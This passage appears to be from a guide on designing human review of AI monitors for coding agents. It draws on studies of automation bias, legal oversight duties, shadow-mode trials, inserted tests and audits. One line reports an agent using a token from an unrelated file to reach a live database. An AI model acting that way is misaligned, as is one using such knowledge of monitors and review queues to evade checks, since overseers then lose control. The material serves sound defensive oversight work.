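This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out many more procedures in the second period, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, which is lower than the rate without AI in the first period. If the software helps at all, patients, workload or some other condition was probably less favourable in the second period. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, a habit they might reverse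 more quickly.

People can also learn to make the same errors as a system. Vicente and Matute showed that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake after it was removed. An organisation that plans to fall back on human review when a monitor fails therefore can't assume that reviewers will perform as they did before they used the monitor.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

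A monitor can show people what it found without telling them what to conclude. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this approach at Google DeepMind. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output.

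The researchers focused on 280 hard sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

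Showing raters only the quotations helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other format improved it significantly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments neither misled nor helped raters.

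As raters gained practice, the quotations stopped making a detectable difference. In a later round, raters without any help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The format with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters significantly worse. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change after a few months.

It is unclear how much the quotations slow raters down. Raters with the quotations judged 14.8 sentences an hour in one round, compared with 25.2 for unassisted raters in the first round. But the unassisted raters also judged many easier sentences, so the quotations may account for little of the difference.

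For a coding agent, the closest equivalent is to list the files a command would delete instead of calling the command safe or dangerous. The trial runs in Caper, described in the last section, produce this kind of evidence, but Caper gives it to a model. The effect of such evidence on human reviewers is unknown.

#### When reasoning helps

Radiologists benefited more from an AI's reasoning than Google DeepMind's raters did. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis without an explanation raised it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either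 gain could be due to chance.

Part of the advantage came from the model itself, which was right in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning also didn't make radiologists much better at rejecting errors. They followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning and 25–31% of those that came with no explanation.

The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading format. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study also did poorly with lists. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right answer in one set of questions, and 16% in another. Offering alternatives doesn't seem to reliably encourage independent thought, although it is commonly used for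 that purpose.

Expertise may explain why the AI's reasoning helped the radiologists and misled the paid raters. A radiologist can compare each step with the image, while a paid rater judges a persuasive paragraph about an unfamiliar topic. Jain and colleagues also chose the sentences on which the AI was least certain, where its reasoning was most likely to be wrong. A developer reading a monitor's explanation is probably closer to the radiologist if the command is in their own project, and closer to the rater if it involves an unfamiliar cloud service.

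#### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A pipeline can also accept the AI's confident verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to people. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checker was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but about 40% of the 280 hard ones. People who review only the hard ones see errors often, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare problems. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 87.7% with the AI alone, 89.3% when people judged the hard ones unassisted, and 91.3% when people judged them with the quotations. Some of the people given quotations had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the final gain.

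This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of AI model, question set and confidence measure on their safety-related questions. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than the better of the people alone and the model alone. Choosing perfectly between the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78%, so people could have improved the results, but the confidence scores seldom showed where.

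### Recording a judgement before the advice

If people commit to an answer before they see the monitor's, its advice can't shape their first impression. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw its analysis first, while the other entered their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

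Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82% after seeing it, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took an average of 688 seconds per case instead of 631. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the group that had to answer first, which suggests that busy people will skip the step if the software lets them.

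The trial did not directly test protection against wrong advice, because the researchers did not insert errors and the AI alone scored higher than either group. When a system is that accurate, people do worse by resisting its advice. Committing to a judgment early should help more when the advice is often wrong.

The order also affected the AI. When it received the doctor's answers first, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little and may make a mistaken doctor more confident. The pipeline can prevent this by withholding the person's answer until the monitor has finished its verdict. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier ignores the agent's explanations.

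Recording the first answer also shows when advice changes a decision for the worse. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so its recommendation can't have changed their minds. An organisation that logs only the final decision could not tell these cases apart.

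### Stating uncertainty and warning about errors

The wording of a warning affects whether people follow an AI's wrong suggestions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify pictures of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. The task was easy enough to do well without the AI. Before starting, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. Although the first two groups had the same information, the first was less likely than the second to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

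A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped in a second experiment. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. Students who were warned before using the AI made fewer errors than those who used it without a warning, but more than those who had no AI. The warning takes only seconds to read, so it is worth including.

Stating the AI's confidence in each verdict did not protect people in Jain and colleagues' study. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on all 280 hard sentences, and the display described such scores as low. Raters who saw the verdict and this figure still did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes than raters who saw neither. The figures were fairly accurate, so the problem was how people used them. A correct "55% likely" still favors one answer, and someone who is unsure may take it.

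### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
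- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

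In the United States, the law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when a decision is urgent. The agency relaxed its position on single answers in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions.

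Spitzer and colleagues' results partly support that change, since radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list. They also support the requirement to show the basis for a recommendation, at least for experts who can check it. But the DeepMind results suggest that people may still be misled by an explanation they are able to review.

#### Whether awareness is enough

The evidence does not support relying on awareness alone. Warnings reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but people still made more errors than those working without AI. Skitka and colleagues' training helped people handle wrong instructions but not missing ones, and the 20-hour course in Pakistan left physicians open to errors in three of six cases. Vicente and Matute also note that the law does not define adequate human supervision or the skills it requires.

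The power to override has a similar weakness, because a person uses it only after noticing that something is wrong. Someone who trusts the monitor's mistaken all-clear has no reason to press the stop button, however easy it is to reach.

Article 14 goes further than awareness for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important, given that Skitka's two-person crews did no better than individuals. If both people start from the same screen with the same suggested match, they may make the same mistake. Having each of them compare the images before seeing the system's score would make the second check more independent, but it would take more staff time per match.

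## Choosing, testing and revising the mode of each check

One pipeline may have to guard against both a leaked password and a minor coding mistake, so an organisation should choose the mode of each check separately. It can do this in six steps:

1. List the harms that the monitored system could cause.
2. For each harm, judge whether anyone could undo it, how fast it happens, how clearly a rule can describe it, what a wrongful stop costs, and how many cases the reviewers can really handle.
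3. Choose a mode.
4. Run the check in shadow mode.
5. Release the check as advice or as a block, starting with a small group.
6. Review the check on a schedule, and change its mode if the evidence supports a change.

The list of harms should start from what the system can reach, because past incidents leave out harms that haven't happened yet. PocketOS's agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, so a list based on the agent's assigned work would have left out the live database.

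### Four checks at one company

Suppose a company has 200 developers, whose coding agents each week run 10,000 sessions and propose 2,000 code changes in total. (All figures for this company are invented.) The company wants to stop agents from sending secrets such as passwords outside the company and from deleting live data. It also wants to find bugs in proposed code and examine suspicious sessions after they end.

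| | Secrets sent outside | Live data deleted | Possible bugs | Suspicious completed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Partly, by changing the password | Only from backups | Usually, before release | Sometimes |
| Time to harm | Seconds | Seconds | Days or weeks | Already past, except for slow or repeated harm |
| Is the rule clear? | Mostly | Yes, if the company lists its live databases | Often not | No |
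| Cost of a wrongful stop | A few minutes | About two hours | A delayed release | No action left to stop |
| Reviewer | Security staff | The database's owner | The developer responsible for the change | Security staff |
| Mode | Hard stop with third-party override | Hard stop with third-party override | Advisory comment | Advisory alert |

The company blocks the first two because a warning would usually arrive too late. The rule for secrets has to cover the destination as well as the content. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before an agent sends code to it.

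Irreversible harm is harder to handle when it is also hard to define. For example, no simple rule separates a helpful email from an embarrassing one when an agent writes to customers. The company could let the agent write only drafts, hold each email for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, or block just the clearest cases. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro prohibit the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to auto mode's classifier.

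### When the queue exceeds capacity

The next table shows a normal week at the company. Most blocks don't need a person, because the agent removes the secret or switches to a test database.

| Check | Flags | Cases for a person | Minutes per case | Hours needed | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 60 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Live data | 25 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Bugs | 600 | 600 | 4 | 40 | 100 |
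| Completed sessions | 200 | 200 | 15 | 50 | 20 |

The bug comments take 40 hours, but 200 developers share the work, at 12 minutes each. Two security staff review the sessions, and each can spend two hours a day on this. They can read 80 sessions a week, which leaves 120 unread. After four weeks, 480 sessions are waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait six weeks. The staff could keep up by spending only six minutes on each session, but they would miss more problems.

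Longer shifts may not help much. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. The EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. These limits may not apply to reading session logs, which is a different task, but a reviewer probably pays less attention to the tenth log of the day than to the first.

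The company can do better by reading the most suspicious sessions first. Suppose the monitor gives each session a score, and a trial shows how many flags at each level are real problems:

| Score | Sessions a week | Real problems | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 50 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Low | 120 | 2 | 30 |

If the staff read the 80 sessions with the highest scores, they will see 18 of the 20 problems, compared with about 8 if they read 80 in order of arrival. But reading 80 sessions takes all 20 hours, so one busy week would create a backlog. The company therefore raises the threshold to flag about 60 sessions a week, which include about 16 of the problems. That leaves five hours for busy weeks and for the tests and audits described below.

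OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents raised a moderate alert for at most about one session in 10,000, according to IT Brief Australia's figures, compared with one in 167 at the company.

### Shadow mode and gradual release

The company gets its estimates by running each check in shadow mode for four weeks and having staff judge a sample of the flags. The check for secrets flags 300 actions a week, but 240 involve dummy passwords that developers use in tests. The company adds those dummy passwords to a list of exceptions, which leaves 60 flags a week. Exempting every test file would have been simpler, but the check would then miss any real password in those files.

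Hospitals also test AI this way, in what researchers call silent trials. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team used the results of one to choose a chest X-ray system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay ran unseen at another hospital for six months and 1,052 admissions.

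A vendor's test results can't replace this step. A researcher quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warns that a tool may work in one hospital but not in another. A coding monitor may likewise do worse at a company with unusual systems. But there is no standard procedure to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that healthcare has no formal guidance for silent trials and that researchers report them in very different ways.

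Shadow mode doesn't stop anything, so the company must keep its existing protections, such as approval prompts for deletions, until the new check goes live. It also can't show how people will respond to advice or what an agent will try after a block. Four weeks may pass without a dangerous deletion, so the company should also run deliberately harmful commands against a copy of its database.

After shadow mode, the company can release the check in stages. Microsoft's *Create and Deploy data loss prevention policies* recommends this for rules that stop employees from sharing sensitive data. An administrator first runs a rule in simulation, then shows warnings to a pilot group without blocking anything, and finally enforces the rule for everyone. Enforcement can also start with a block that users can override if they give a reason. Their reasons help the administrator find false alarms before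 removing the override.

### Measuring whether a person adds anything

A reviewer is worth having only if they improve decisions enough to justify their time. To measure this, the company needs to know what the reviewer decided in each case and what the right decision was, so someone has to check a sample of cases afterwards, including requests the reviewer refused.

Suppose the database owners receive 130 requests in a quarter to override blocked deletions. An audit finds that 12 of them would have deleted data someone still needed. Restoring the data would have taken 40 hours in each case. Refusing a legitimate request wastes two hours, and each review takes 12 minutes. The table compares two reviewers who might handle these requests.

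| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 115 of 130 | 115 of 130 |
| Harmful requests refused | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 6 of 118 | 14 of 118 |
| Total cost, including review time | 158 hours | 494 hours |

Both reviewers approve 88% of requests, so their approval rates don't distinguish them. Approving everything without review would lose 480 hours, and refusing everything would lose 236. The careful reviewer is better than either policy, while the careless one is slightly worse than having no reviewer. If the careful reviewer caught only seven of the harmful requests, refusing everything would lose slightly less time.

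Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI use Auto-review's approval rate only to measure how much the reviewing agent gets in the way, and they test its safety separately. In live use, they also track delays, user overrides and the commands that most often need review.

The hospital studies showed that override rates have the same weakness as approval rates. The comments clinicians leave when overriding an alert can be more useful, because they may show whether the alert was wrong, late or merely inconvenient. *Why do users override alerts?* uses a language model to summarise such comments.

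To test advice on less serious problems, the company could hide the bug comments on a random 10% of code changes and compare what share of each group later needs a fix. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar way for hospitals to test versions of an alert. With 2,000 changes a week, a drop from 5% to 4% in the share needing a fix would be only just detectable after three months. The company should still show any comment about a severe bug, and it can't use this method for deletions of live data.

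### Inserted test cases

Real problems may be too rare to show how well a reviewer is doing. Airports address this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they suspect something, and the system immediately shows them whether the item was a test. Many countries require airports to use this method (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

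The largest evaluation here is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, during which the system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

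Screeners whose detection rate on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. A reviewer who scores 90% on inserted tests may therefore catch fewer than 90% of real problems.

A reliable score also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. It took about 100 tests per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, while the tests were still fairly hard. A score that affects someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

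Scores become less informative when the tests are too easy. The average detection rate at the airport rose over the four years, which left less difference between good and weak screeners. By the last six months, it took 189 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images as the average detection rate approaches 90%. They could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, so the study is better evidence that inserted tests measure performance than that they improve it.

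Tests can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 screeners examine images from an airport's system. About one test image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Badly aligned items lowered the miss rate only slightly. Without them, it would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

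Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers applied the same idea to approval prompts. The company in the example could edit recordings of old sessions to show the agent doing something harmful, such as uploading a customer list, and add three edited recordings to the review queue each week. Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, as the screeners did, but not which sessions are tests.

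After a quarter, the company has results from 39 tests. If reviewers caught 31 of them, their detection rate was 79%, but allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 89%. This is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to rank the two reviewers. At this pace, it would take more than a year to give each of them 100 tests.

Tests placed directly in the queue measure only the reviewers. If the company feeds the edited recordings to the monitor first, it can also measure how many the monitor misses. A test of an approval prompt must not run anything dangerous if the person approves it.

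However, inserted tests can get screeners into the habit of wrongly assuming that a bag is safe when the system tells them a suspicious item was not a test. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing with covert tests partly for this reason. At the company, reviewers should have to finish investigating a suspicious session even after they learn that it is not a test.

### Audits of overrides and unflagged cases

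Inserted tests contain only the problems that somebody thought of, so the company also needs to audit real cases. To audit overrides, staff should read a random sample of dismissed comments and granted exceptions. They need to see what the person who made each decision saw at the time, because a decision can look foolish in hindsight.

Penda Health's audit of an early version of AI Consult is a useful model. Korom and colleagues describe how Penda's quality team took 100 random cases and compared the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. The team gave 64 pieces of advice the top score of 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a neutral 3, and could not assess one case. None of the advice was unsafe. By comparing the notes, the team also found that clinicians often ignored good advice, which scoring the advice alone would have missed.

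Unflagged cases are harder to audit because there are so many. Suppose the company's security staff read ten random unflagged sessions a week and find no problems in 130 sessions over a quarter. If 2.3% of unflagged sessions were bad, the staff would have about a 5% chance of finding none. With about 9,940 unflagged sessions a week, the company therefore can't rule out missing about 230 bad sessions a week, compared with the roughly 16 that the monitor flags.

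Staff will find more problems if they read sessions that scored just below the threshold. In the example, the 140 sessions that the company stopped flagging when it raised the threshold contain about four real problems a week, or one in 35. Reading some of these helps show whether the threshold is too high. It won't reveal problems that the monitor rates as completely harmless, so the company still needs the random sample and reports from employees and customers.

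### Cleaning up old alerts

Organisations tend to add alerts faster than they remove them. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* reports that the number of alerts released in one institution's records system grew from 13 to 117 in five years.

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a programme called Clickbusters to clean up the alerts in its electronic health records. The centre's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020) reports that one alert prompted anaesthetists to advise unconscious patients in the operating theatre to lose weight. Another prompted clinicians to refer patients to a programme that no longer existed.

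*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a hospital's clean-up of its alerts. Before the clean-up, the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Of these, 42,982 interrupted the clinician, and clinicians accepted only 9.1% of the interruptions. Volunteers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, reviewed 84 alerts in two rounds of about three months. They turned off 10, changed 42 and left 32 unchanged.

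This removed 71,227 appearances a week, or about 15%. More than half of the reduction came from turning off one alert about managing chronic illness, which had appeared about 40,800 times a week. A hospital with little time should therefore start with its most frequent alerts. McCoy and colleagues ranked theirs by total appearances plus ten times the number of interruptions that clinicians overrode.

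For each alert, the volunteer read its rules and history, looked at real cases and comments from people who had overridden it, and checked the medical evidence. They then discussed any change with the people responsible, tested it and monitored the results. Some changes kept an alert but made it less intrusive. For example, one volunteer replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a marker beside the reading.

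The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and volunteers spent from 2 to more than 20 hours each. McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts appeared. They did not measure whether patients did better or whether any useful warnings disappeared, so a hospital that copies the programme should check both.

A clean-up also has to be repeated. Vanderbilt reviews every alert at least once every two years and holds monthly meetings about alerts with low acceptance rates, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022). Software can help find improvements. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* applied it to Vanderbilt's 2019 alert data, which predates the clean-up, and estimated that the suggestions experts approved could eliminate 9.3% of alert appearances. Staff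 had already found some of the same changes through manual reviews done after that data was collected.

The physician David Bates told EHRIntelligence that an alert is probably not worth an interruption if it has less than a one in three chance of changing what the clinician does. This threshold is a sensible starting point for routine advice, but it doesn't account for how much harm is at stake. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* were more willing to accept false alarms about serious dangers.

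Suppose 250 of the company's 600 weekly bug comments are of one type, and developers act on only 4% of those. Removing that type would save almost 17 hours a week. Before doing so, the company should read the ten or so comments that led to a change, in case one prevented a serious failure.

The company reviews its blocks every month and its advisory checks every six months. It also reviews all four checks whenever it adopts a new model, because a different agent may make different mistakes. After each change to a monitor, the company tests it on old cases as well as new ones. When Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier, the new version caught about half of the test cases the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

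### Who may grant an exception

A blocking gate needs a way to let legitimate actions through. GitHub, a code-hosting service, can block uploads of code that contains passwords or similar secrets. GitHub's *Delegated bypass* explains that an organisation can choose who may bypass the block, while everyone else has to ask a reviewer. The reviewer receives an email and has seven days to respond before the request expires, according to GitHub's *About bypass requests for push protection*.

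A seven-day wait may be fine for an upload that isn't urgent, but not for a deletion needed to repair a failing service. The company sets its time limits according to how much harm a delay could do. Security staff answer requests about secrets within 30 minutes during working hours. The database's owner answers requests about live data within 15 minutes at any hour, and a deputy takes over if the owner doesn't reply. In an emergency, a senior engineer can approve a deletion alone, and someone else reviews the decision the next day.

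The person who wants the action can't approve it in ordinary cases. Each exception covers one exact command and expires after an hour, so an agent can't reuse it for something else. The company tracks the slowest answers as well as the average, because a good average can hide delays like those in the warfarin trial.

GitHub also lets organisations exempt trusted automated accounts, whose uploads then skip the check. This is convenient for a program that moves code between systems, but dangerous if a coding agent can use the same account. Each exemption should have an owner and an end date.

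Some actions may need to be handled outside the automated check. For example, Anthropic's auto mode never approves sending secrets externally, even at the user's request. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it harder to approve the action by habit.

### Moving between advice and blocking

The company turns advice into a block only if it meets all of these conditions:

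- People often ignore correct advice, and harm follows. Coaching has not solved the problem, although it helped to halve the "left in red" rate at Penda.
- Reviewers who judge the same flags separately almost always agree on which are correct.
- The expected harm from letting flagged actions through exceeds the cost of wrongly stopping the harmless ones.
- Reviewers have shown in a pilot that they can answer exception requests in time.

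These conditions may apply to only part of a check. Suppose ten of the weekly bug comments concern irreversible database changes. An audit finds that 95% of these comments are correct, but developers ignore a third of them, and ignoring two of them has led to outages. The company can block the database changes that the check flags in this way and leave its other comments as advice.

A blocking check should become advisory again if its wrongful stops do more harm than the check prevents, or if reviewers can't keep up with the exception requests. If the harm it prevents is too serious to rely on advice, the company should narrow the rule or add reviewers instead. For example, a supplier might start using order numbers that look like passwords, which raises exception requests from 10 to 60 a week. The company can return the part of the rule that matches those numbers to shadow mode and keep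 blocking whatever the rest of the rule matches.

Someone must have the authority to make these changes quickly. At the company, the person responsible for a check can switch it from blocking to advisory for 24 hours if it is disrupting work, but only the head of security can do this for checks on secrets or live data. A longer change needs a written reason and a date for the next review, so that a temporary fix doesn't become permanent by accident.

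The table lists signs that a check needs attention before its next scheduled review. Most of these signs have more than one possible cause, so staff should read some of the cases before changing the threshold or mode.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more requests and catch fewer inserted tests | Habitual approval, or too many requests | Time spent on each request |
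| The oldest unread flag gets older every week | The queue exceeds capacity | Flags and review hours per week |
| Reviewers grant nearly every exception | The rule is too broad, or reviewers approve without checking | A sample of granted requests |
| Flags suddenly fall close to zero | The monitor has failed, or users have found a way around it | Whether the monitor still flags a known bad case |
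| Flags suddenly rise | A new agent, a new data format or a real incident | Whether most flags come from one source |
| Reviewers catch almost every inserted test | The tests are too easy or look artificial | Results on new, harder tests |
| Developers stop acting on one type of comment | The comment is outdated, wrong or badly timed | The reasons developers give for dismissing it |
| Serious problems come to light only through employees or customers | The monitor has a blind spot, or its threshold is too high | The monitor's scores for those cases |
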